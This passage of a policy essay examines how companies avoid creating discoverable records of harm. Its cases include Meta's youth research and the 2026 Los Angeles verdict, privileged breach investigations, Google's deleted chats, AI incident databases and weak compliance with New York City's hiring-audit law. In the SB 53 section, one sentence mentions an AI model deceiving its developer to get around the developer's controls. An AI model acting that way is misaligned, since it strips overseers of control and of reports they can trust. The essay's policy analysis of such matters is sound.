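Meta denies the wider allegations too. A spokeswoman called them a "predetermined and false narrative" and said Meta had no blanket ban on research about under-13s. The company also says that its lawyers never edit results and that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. The whistleblowers reply that they ran many of those studies, and that their complaint is about the questions they could not ask. The number of studies shows that Meta did not stop testing altogether, but it cannot settle whether Meta steered research away from the most damaging findings, as the whistleblowers allege.

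Meta also lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, under a plan called Project Salsa, so fewer children counted as under age. Sattizahn cites an internal presentation that describes the change as an "alternative" response to pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which wanted Meta to find and remove more under-age accounts. The effect on inspectability was mixed. Accounts for ten- to twelve-year-olds need a parent's approval, so some children who would have claimed to be older could now appear in the records at their real age.

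### Internal research in front of a jury

A verdict in Los Angeles shows how much such records can cost a company. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from 11, and that their design had made her compulsive, anxious and depressed. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded her $6 million. Half was compensation, of which Meta owed 70 per cent. The other half was punitive damages, with $2.1 million owed by Meta and $900,000 by Google, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The jurors found by ten votes to two that both companies knew their designs were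 dangerous and failed to warn users, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The companies' own documents were central to that finding. According to a Meta memo described in Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. According to another document, to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as "tweens". Kaley's lawyer said in his closing argument that documents showed senior staff knew their products harmed young people. The companies argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, and that Kaley's medical records pointed to abuse at home.

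The punitive damages doubled the award. In California, a jury can grant them only for malice, oppression or fraud, which plaintiffs commonly prove by showing that the defendant knew of a danger. If the whole punitive sum is attributed to the defendant's knowledge, L1 was twice L0. The firm in the earlier illustration chose not to test because of a much smaller gap.

That calculation probably overstates how much safety research hurt the companies. The document about tweens is business strategy, and any app company would keep figures like the one on returning 11-year-olds. Meta would have had both in its files even if it had never studied mental health. The jury also punished the companies for failing to warn, and a company that had published its findings could have argued that it did warn. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, testified in Los Angeles and at a New Mexico trial that ended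 a day earlier with a $375 million verdict against Meta. He told CNBC, in an article quoted by Currier, that the internal findings seemed to contradict the way Meta portrayed itself in public. On his account, the damage came from the gap between what Meta knew and what it told people, which a company can avoid by publishing its findings as well as by not doing the research.

Meta has been accused more directly of abandoning a study because of its result. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The accusation comes from school districts that are suing Meta and obtained the documents in discovery, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings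 Allege* (2025). Meta says that it stopped because the method was flawed. Whatever the reason, never starting the study would have protected Meta more than shutting it down, since the first results survived and reached the school districts' lawyers.

The Los Angeles verdict is not final. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported in July. In August, Meta settled a separate case with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories. It admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether its rivals accept similar terms. The states had claimed, among other things, that Meta broke COPPA by relying on the ages that users typed in (Smalley, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*, 2026).

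*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that within a year Meta must be able to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart, with set levels of accuracy. Once this applies, Meta can no longer stay outside COPPA by not finding out which users are children. An independent auditor will have access to raw data, internal documents and staff, but the public may see little of what the auditor finds, because the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

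### Risk assessments that a developer chooses to make

A knowledge trigger can also depend on which documents a company produces. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. LawAI, a legal think tank, pointed out in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026) that the law covers only the assessments a developer chooses to do. A developer that runs one superficial study instead of six can therefore send a short, reassuring summary, without the worrying results that the other studies might have found and that it would have had to report.

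SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has a similar weakness. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report this only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI objects that no developer can judge this with confidence. The developer would normally have to investigate further to judge it at all, and the investigation might create a duty to report.

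Another part of SB 53 limits how much testing a developer could skip. A large developer must publish a risk framework that covers internal use, and must follow it. A developer that promises monthly tests and runs none breaks the law, but it could still leave itself room by describing the tests vaguely. The EU's AI Act leaves less room because it requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them, although it is uncertain how far the Act applies to models that never go on the European market.

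SB 53 gives developers an incentive to assess less, but there is no public evidence that any developer has cut back its internal assessments because of the quarterly summaries. The law has been in force for less than a year, and developers have strong reasons of their own to study models that write their code and run on their networks. After Meta began restricting its own researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in researchers who study the impact of their models, according to the CNBC article that Currier quotes. It is unclear whether they will continue after the March verdicts. LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk, which developers would have to submit whether or not they had assessed anything. It would also add a duty to detect incidents.

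The Meta documents contain one early example of how a study of AI can later be used against a company. According to the senators' letter, Meta had surveyed parents about children's use of generative AI by December 2023. The parents wanted more controls because they worried about inappropriate content. The senators cited this alongside later reports that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual exchanges with children, and asked for all of the company's research on the subject. Without the survey, they would not have had a date by which Meta had heard the concern.

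### Bias tests without demographic data

A company cannot compare how its CV-screening tool treats black and white applicants without knowing their race, and many companies do not have that information. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness and found that difficulty getting demographic data was widespread. The obstacles included privacy law, anti-discrimination law and reluctance inside their own organisations.

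A rule can keep a firm from collecting the data needed to test for bias, even when the firm is not trying to avoid testing. US law has long required mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex, but has generally barred lenders from asking about race for other loans, such as car loans. The ban was meant to prevent discrimination. A bank can therefore use recorded answers to test its mortgage model for racial bias, but to test its car-loan model it has to estimate race, usually from surnames and addresses. In Europe, data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category that companies may process only under narrow exceptions, and a cautious lawyer may advise against collecting it at all.

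A firm can also have legal reasons to prefer not to hold ethnicity data. In the United States, employers can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages one group without a good business reason, even if they did not intend it to. If the firm's records showed that one group passed at 0.6 times the rate of another, that would be a rejected applicant's best evidence. Without ethnicity data, neither the applicant nor the firm can calculate this ratio. But having a motive does not prove that the firm acted on it, because an honest firm under strict privacy rules would lack the same data.

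The firm's other conduct is more informative about its motives. Some employers already collect ethnicity on a voluntary form for their staffing statistics. If such an employer keeps those answers from the team that tests its hiring software, privacy law may still be the reason, but the employer cannot say that the data do not exist. A firm with no data could ask applicants to volunteer their ethnicity for testing, or test the software with matched CVs that differ only in the name. If it has the means to do so and repeatedly declines, avoidance becomes a more likely explanation.

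New York City's hiring law requires the published audit summary to state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown. If a tool scored 10,000 applicants and the audit covers 900, readers can tell that the audit's ratio is weak evidence about the other 9,100, but not why those applicants' data are missing.

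## Not writing things down

A company can test its system, find a fault and still leave an inspector almost nothing to read. The people who found the fault may report it by phone, describe it in vague terms or write only to a lawyer. The company then keeps some of the knowledge, but only until those people forget it or change jobs.

### How a warning becomes evidence

Suppose an engineer on the CV-screening tool emails her manager that the new version marks down applicants with foreign degrees, and that the company should delay the release. The manager releases it anyway. Two years later a rejected applicant sues, and her lawyer uses discovery to demand every message about bias in the tool, so the company has to hand over the email. It shows a date by which the company knew of the problem, the name of someone who knew, and a precaution the company could have taken. The applicant would have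 struggled to prove any of this without the email.

The email can also mislead the jury. The engineer's colleagues may have looked into her warning the next day and found that she was mistaken. If they told her so in the corridor, the jury will read her warning with no written record of what they found.

Casper and colleagues point to *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California case about the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Casper and colleagues also quote a 2016 guide for companies from the legal website FindLaw. Its cautionary example is an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible liability in a design, but a safety programme needs engineers to report such concerns.

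Companies that fear their records could be used against them may ask staff to report problems orally, edit judgements out of written reports, send work through lawyers to gain legal privilege, or delete messages after a day. Much of this is legal. An American company generally has to preserve relevant documents only once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and that duty does not require it to create any.

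### Breach investigations without a report

The most detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity. After hackers break into a company's network, the company usually hires a forensic firm to find out how they did it. Lawyers often run these investigations, partly because their involvement may keep the findings out of court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about how this practice affects the investigations.

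US courts protect a forensic firm's work from disclosure only if its purpose was to help lawyers give advice or prepare for a lawsuit. Judges infer the purpose from details such as who hired the firm, who paid it, who read its report and whether the report recommended repairs. A report that explains a break-in and tells the IT department what to fix looks like ordinary business, so protection tends to be weaker for reports that are more useful to the people who run the network.

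Court rulings have made lawyers more cautious about written reports. The bank Capital One had used the forensic firm Mandiant since 2015. After a breach, it signed a new agreement for almost the same services, but with its outside lawyers in charge. In 2020 a federal court refused to protect Mandiant's report from disclosure. *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* (Milch, 2021) describes a case in which the law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in January 2021. After a hack exposed a client's personal information, the client sued and asked for the investigators' report. Because Clark Hill had shared the report with its leadership, its IT team and the FBI, the court concluded that it was not just for the lawsuit. Milch, a former general counsel of Verizon, quotes lessons that another law firm, Debevoise, drew from the case, including limiting who sees a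 report, separating recommendations from findings, and considering whether to have a report at all.

Many lawyers had already stopped asking for written reports. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half routinely told forensic firms not to write one. One lawyer received written reports in about 75 per cent of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25 per cent afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to document all the client's mistakes.

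When lawyers did allow a report, they shaped its wording. They asked for facts only, and one banned adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers especially wanted to keep recommendations out. One explained that if a report lists nine repairs and the client makes three, the other six could be used against the client after the next breach. Some lawyers passed on the recommendations orally instead, while others summarised them in their own memo, which privilege was more likely to cover.

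Lawyers were more willing to order a report if the client's security had been good. Several said they would be unlikely to ask for one if the investigation had found very poor security. The existing reports would therefore make companies' security look better than it was, and companies with poor security, which have the most to learn, would be less likely to have the findings in writing.

The hacked companies lose information that they paid for. A client that only heard the advice cannot easily check a year later whether it followed all of it. Some advice is too detailed to give orally, such as the lists of 7,000 internet addresses to block or allow that one investigator mentioned. IT managers lose a document that they could use to argue for a bigger budget. The investigation slows down when requests for information have to go through lawyers, and one investigator said that evidence can disappear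 in the meantime. Some lawyers prefer to hire a forensic firm that has never worked for the client, because courts are more likely to protect its findings. That firm then has to learn the network during the emergency.

Insurers almost never receive anything in writing from the forensic firm. One broker said lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photos. The information insurers get on calls is often inaccurate or too vague to improve their estimates of risk. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter overhauled the company's model of such attacks but had to rely on personal understanding instead of data. Insurers accept the lack of written reports partly because they would have to pay if a report helped someone sue their customer. Some also admit they would not know how to use the reports.

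How much regulators learned depended on their power. A state insurance regulator could usually make hacked insurers share information by threatening their licences. Many lawyers saw no point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission because they thought it either lacked the staff to bring a case or punished companies however helpful they had been. One regulator rarely obtained reports but often didn't need them to establish a violation, because it could question the company's IT staff by phone. A missing report may therefore hinder law enforcement in a single case less than it hinders insurers trying to learn from many cases.

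Fear of legal discovery generally did not stop companies from testing their defences before a breach. Most interviewees thought the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk. Lawyers instead toned down the results, for example by removing dramatic language or leaving a damning assessment in draft. A firm worried about its test results may therefore keep testing and change only what it writes down.

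Interviews cannot show how common each practice is or how much it weakens security. The law may also not be the whole cause. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and law firms that specialise in breaches gain business when clients believe secrecy is vital. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that lawyers often overestimate the benefits of secrecy. But it is hard to doubt that lawyers keep reports from being written, because the lawyers interviewed admitted it and the investigators and insurers described the same thing.

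### Google's deleted chats

For years, Google's internal chat tool deleted messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. US states said in a motion that Google announced this setting in a 2008 memo that also mentioned "significant legal and regulatory matters", according to a summary in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* by Edelman, a critic of the company. Above the Law (2024) reported that Google kept deleting chats even after it knew of an antitrust investigation.

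Three federal judges have criticised how Google handled evidence. Judge Donato found that Google had failed to preserve chats and had intended to keep them out of the case (*In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*, 2023). He later told a jury that it could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised online search, wrote that it had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", according to New India Abroad. He was not surprised that the case lacked openly anticompetitive messages. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, ruling against Google over advertising technology, criticised its "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" and its misuse of privilege (IPWatchdog, *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google*, 2025).

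The US Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion to Sanction Google* (2022) alleged that Google used privilege to hide ordinary business documents. Documents later filed in the advertising case, which 404 Media describes, include instructions to address an email to a lawyer, mark it as privileged and ask the lawyer a question.

Google denies mishandling evidence. It had told employees that some chats, like telephone calls, were not meant to last, and in 2023 it changed its policy to preserve more of them. Many companies delete old messages simply to save storage or protect privacy. However, the judges reached their conclusions after hearing both sides, so their findings are stronger evidence about one company than interviews could provide.

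Google lost these cases even though it had deleted the chats. Mehta and Brinkema imposed no sanctions because they could rule against the company without the missing messages, as ABA Journal and Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reported. An antitrust case can rest on contracts, prices and market shares, which a company has to record to run its business. A negligence case about an AI accident may depend much more on what the engineers knew, and their chats may be the only record of that.

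### Central bankers and civil servants

Hacked companies and antitrust defendants have unusually strong reasons to avoid records. The US Federal Reserve is a test case where those reasons are weaker. Its interest-rate committee taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members did not know that the staff kept full transcripts. They found out in October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, and it soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay.

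Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, recorded whether members voiced disagreement with the interest rate that Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed. Members did so less often once they knew the public would read their words.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found that publication both helped and harmed the committee's discussions. They used software to sort the discussions into topics, and compared newer members with experienced ones, because newer members had more of a reputation to build and publication should have affected them more. After 1993 the newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when they discussed the state of the economy. But when the committee debated what to do, they spoke up less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. The researchers also measured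 how far each member's choice of topics influenced what others talked about later. On that measure the newer members became more influential, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

Committee members could not edit the transcript or stop one from being made, so publication could change only what they said in the meeting. They also risked embarrassment, whereas a company risks having to pay damages. Neither study could observe what members told each other before the meeting.

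In the United Kingdom, anyone has been able to request documents from public bodies since the Freedom of Information Act took full effect in 2005. Tony Blair, whose government passed the Act, later called himself a "nincompoop" for it because he thought officials needed to discuss difficult decisions in confidence. In *Does FOI Work?*, Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) of University College London's Constitution Unit found little evidence that the Act had made central government officials less willing to give frank advice or keep records. Officials had other reasons to be careful, such as leaks, and they also feared the consequences of having no record of a decision. Such an effect is hard to rule out, though, because it would consist largely of documents that nobody wrote.

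The contrast with the breach lawyers probably comes from how readers can use the documents. A British official whose memo becomes public may face a bad headline, and the Act has exemptions for much policy advice. A breach report can help someone win damages from the company that commissioned it. Firms are therefore more likely to avoid keeping records under a rule that exposes them to lawsuits than under one that only lets the public read more documents.

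### Records of AI failures

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives the most direct account of this problem in AI. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and expected companies to build and share collections of their own. Eight years later, few had. He argues that this is because a catalogue of AI incidents is a list of harms, and a claim for damages has to start from a harm. A detailed, honest account of a failure would help engineers prevent a repeat, but the next claimant's lawyer could obtain it in discovery. He expects the March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google to make companies more reluctant.

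McGregor adds that many companies do collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. An inspector who knows to ask for these records could still reconstruct some incidents, even if the company provides no list of them. This would take longer, and a bug report may include the faulty output but not who was harmed.

His account draws on many conversations with companies and governments rather than a count of what companies record. Companies also have reasons besides liability to keep incidents private, including their reputation and the cost of investigating. He advises them to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Experience in cybersecurity suggests a drawback, since forensic investigators complained that lawyers garbled the technical advice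 they passed on. An engineer who receives a requirement without knowing about the incident behind it may also not see where else it applies.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI, also expect companies to suppress findings that could prove negligence. They base this on cyber insurance and see no reason why AI should be different. McGregor and Casper are among the report's many authors, so it does not independently support either of them.

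Little public evidence exists about specific kinds of AI record. American employment lawyers often advise clients to run a bias audit of a hiring tool under legal privilege. A New York City employer could do this before commissioning the audit that the city requires it to publish. If the private result is bad, the employer can fix the tool or drop it, which helps applicants. But the public sees only the published audit and cannot tell how many private ones came before it.

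Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, also release long safety reports with their main models. These include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and describe failures that a claimant's lawyer could quote. Fear of lawsuits therefore does not suppress all records of danger, although readers cannot compare the reports with the internal findings that the developers left out.

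AI companies also delete logs for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that it had promised users it would remove deleted chats within 30 days. The court ended the ongoing requirement to keep them that autumn. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, create a similar conflict, because a full log of an agent's work may contain its user's emails and files. There is no public evidence that developers have started deleting agent logs sooner to avoid legal discovery.

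### Whether good records protect a firm

Casper and colleagues blame the suppression of records on the lack of a duty to keep them, so they want the law to require records and let outsiders read them. If every developer had to document how it assesses and reduces risks, a court could compare developers' records, and careless developers would look bad beside careful ones. They call the resulting pressure the "7D effect", short for "the Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". They offer little direct evidence for it. Some support comes from the Federal Reserve, where nobody could opt out of the record and newer members prepared better.

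Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think that good records already benefit at least careful firms. In a 1932 American case, a court held a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none. A court could likewise judge an AI developer by what is reasonable instead of what is usual, and could look to voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. A developer whose records prove that it followed the framework would then have a defence. Their supporting examples from other industries include research on nuclear power, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that records of good governance can greatly reduce an operator's exposure to liability.

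These examples come mostly from industries where regulators demand extensive records. They show that documentation can help a firm defend itself, but not that firms would keep candid records if they didn't have to. By the same argument, records hurt a firm that falls short. Kierans and colleagues themselves say that developers who acknowledge catastrophic risks and promise to follow a standard are easier to hold to it.

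An example with invented numbers shows where the two arguments part. Suppose a firm has found a fault, and someone sues it after an accident. Without any record of its safety work, the firm loses half of such cases. If a report proves that it found the fault and repaired it, it loses 20 per cent. If the report proves that it found the fault and did nothing, it loses 80 per cent. Let s be the chance that the firm makes the repair. Its chance of losing with a report is

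0.2s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.8 − 0.6s

This is below 0.5 only if s is above 0.5. A firm gains from writing things down if it expects to repair most of what it finds, as Kierans and colleagues argue, and from not writing them down if it expects to leave most faults alone, as Casper and colleagues fear. A firm that can wait until it knows whether it will repair a fault does best to write up only the faults it fixes. The breach lawyers did much the same when they ordered reports mainly for clients with good security.

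AI developers may often be on the wrong side of that line. Red-teamers can usually find new ways to make a model misbehave faster than the developer can block them, so a complete red-team report lists many faults that remain at release. A bias audit of the CV-screening tool fits Kierans and colleagues' argument better, because it covers one question and the developer can often act on the result.

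A duty to keep records changes the calculation by penalising a firm for writing nothing down. If a missing report raised the chance of losing from 50 to 70 per cent, the firm in the example would do better to write one even if it expected to make the repair only one time in five.

The payment-card industry shows that such a duty can work. Its contracts require a certified investigator to examine a breach of card data and share the findings with the industry's standards body. Lawyers who would otherwise avoid a report accept that this one will exist and that claimants can get it. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target commissioned a second, privileged investigation alongside the required one, but none of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed recommended doing this to protect secrets, mainly because it costs too much.

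A firm that must produce a document can still make it bland. Where privacy law required a report to regulators, one breach lawyer wrote a separate one for them and withheld the privileged one. Casper and colleagues' remedy is therefore likely to work best for records that leave the writer little choice of wording, such as test scores, logs and repair dates. It is less likely to produce an engineer's frank opinion that a system is not ready for release.

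## Deciding that the rule does not apply

Many AI rules leave a firm to judge for itself whether its system is covered, and so whether it must test the system or keep records about it. The bank that uses the CV-screening tool, for example, could send its lawyer the definition in New York City's hiring law and a description of how its recruiters use the scores. If the lawyer concludes that the law does not cover the tool, the bank keeps the opinion on file and continues to use the tool. It does not have to tell the city or the applicants, and privilege will usually keep the opinion out of any later lawsuit. An outsider therefore cannot tell this bank from one that has no such tool or one that is breaking the law.

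### A definition that depends on how the employer decides

Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase to three situations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

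These conditions describe how the employer uses the software, not the software itself. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*, point out that two employers could use the same model and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies. An outsider can check whether a firm's revenue meets a threshold, but not how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

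Even the employer may misjudge that weight. Suppose a bank ranks applicants by combining three marks out of 100, which are the tool's score (weighted at 33 per cent), a recruiter's rating (34 per cent) and a manager's rating (33 per cent). By these weights, the tool doesn't outweigh the other criteria, so the law does not seem to cover it. But suppose the recruiter and the manager give nearly everyone between 70 and 75, while the tool's scores run from 20 to 95. Each human rating can then change an applicant's total by less than 2 points, while the tool's score can change it by almost 25. The tool therefore determines most of the ranking, possibly without the bank noticing.

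The definition also gives employers a reason to add a human reviewer, even one who does very little. If a recruiter approves every rejection the tool suggests, the employer can describe the tool as "decision support" and say the recruiter decides. Groves and colleagues know of no product that fully replaces human judgement in hiring, so in practice the reach of the law depends on what "substantially assist" means.

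A recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each and probably adds little. Her rate of agreement with the tool doesn't prove this, because she would also agree with a good tool after reading carefully. An inspector could learn more by asking recruiters to judge a sample of CVs without seeing the scores. If they then disagreed with the tool much more often than usual, the scores were probably influencing their decisions. But the inspector can only ask for this test if she knows the bank uses a tool.

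Other lawmakers and courts have set a lower bar. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee sign the refusal. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 covers hiring tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A tool can be a substantial factor without outweighing everything else, so the bank's 33 per cent would probably not exempt it. However, the law requires notices, not audits, and the employer is still the first to judge whether its own process is covered.

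Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of New York City's rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues conclude that it became so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. Many of their interviewees sell audits and lose business when a client decides it is exempt, but the public comments support their account of which side wanted the narrower definition.

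### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for the documents the law requires. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They acted as job seekers would and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

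Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

Wright and colleagues call the result for about 95 per cent of employers "null compliance", which means that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot tell whether the law applied. They reject the conclusion that all these employers broke the law, and list seven possible explanations for the missing evidence. The employer may have no such tool, may have judged its tool exempt, or may send its notices by email or post. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have put the documents where few people would find them, or have decided to withhold a finished audit. Some of these situations are lawful and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell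 them apart by looking at the employer's website.

The share of covered employers that posted the required audit depends on how many of the 267 employers use a tool that the law covers, and that number is unknown. If only the 14 employers that posted audits use one, the share is 100%. If a fifth of the 267 do, it is about a quarter, and if half do, it is about one in ten.

In 23 of the 26 replies to the researchers' emails, employers said that the law did not apply to them. Two other employers sent audits that the students had missed, which shows how hard the documents were to find. Some of the public statements were also confusing. One employer published an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on such tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs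 every other criterion.

The search mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also searched when the law was new, and some employers may have posted audits later.

### Employers with nothing to post

Many of the employers that disclosed nothing may not have been required to. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but their figures include products that schedule interviews or match candidates with openings. The city's law covers only tools that produce something like a score, a ranking or a category, and only if the employer relies heavily on the result. Nobody has a reliable count of employers that meet both conditions.

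Some employers also seem to have stopped using these tools in the city. One of the 26 that replied said it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider whether they need the tool. Many applicants would also welcome an employer actually giving the score less weight. It is unknown whether applicants are treated more fairly as a result, because employers do not have to publish the same figures for decisions that people make without these tools.

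But innocent explanations do not account for all of the silence. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

The published audits also look better than auditors would expect. Only nine of their 386 ratios of selection or scoring rates were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Yet auditors said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below it. The most likely reason for the gap is that employers with bad results do not publish them.

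Other reasons are possible. The ratios came from only 13 distinct reports, so they are weaker evidence than 386 separate measurements would be. The city's rules allow reports to leave out ratios for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and the reports left out a fifth of the ratios on this basis. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick data that made a client look excellent, although the auditor would not do so.

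At least one employer removed an audit report from its website before the students began their search. The report had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions and may simply have stopped using the tool. Groves and colleagues had found 19 reports in an earlier search, five of them from vendors that the law does not bind, and some of those later went offline.

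### Why a lawyer might advise against posting

Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no minimum result. If the CV tool passes black applicants at 0.6 times the rate of white applicants, the law lets the bank keep using it as long as the bank publishes the figure. But other laws prohibit discrimination in hiring, and the published figure could become the main evidence in a rejected applicant's lawsuit. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes the figure because a city requires it. Wright and colleagues therefore suspect that some lawyers regard breaking the city's law as the smaller risk. They put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

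To compare the two risks with invented numbers, suppose that publishing a bad ratio raises the chance of a successful $5 million claim by one percentage point, which costs the bank $50,000 on average. If the city has a 2 per cent chance of catching a bank that stays silent and fines it the full amount, silence costs about $11,000 on average. Publishing is cheaper only if the chance of a full fine is above about 9 per cent. The city could make publishing the cheaper choice by enforcing the law more often, without raising the fine.

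The threat from federal agencies has shrunk since the study, because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. But applicants can still sue, and they could obtain a withheld audit in discovery. An employer that fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to decide that it is exempt before it commissions an audit.

Employers also have a practical reason to prefer an exemption, because the law places the duty on them but the vendor often holds the data that the auditor needs. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing over data and that confidentiality agreements were also an obstacle. An employer facing months of argument with its vendor may readily accept a legal opinion that it does not need an audit.

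### Complaints from people who cannot know

The city has relied mainly on complaints to find employers that break the law. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites the public to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. A rejected applicant will rarely know that the employer used a tool, let alone that it counted for more than anything else in the decision.

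In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for a consultancy that offers audits of hiring tools.

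The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt note that all 32 had already published an audit, so the review could not show whether employers that had published nothing were exempt. Publishing an audit also made an employer more likely to be checked, which is another reason not to publish.

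Deciding whether a tool falls under the law takes technical knowledge that the department admitted it largely lacked. It had an agreement to get help from the city's technology office but did not consistently use it for these decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because an employer that wrongly declares itself exempt leaves no such evidence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allowed the department to investigate on its own initiative, though Wright and colleagues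 had written that it did not.

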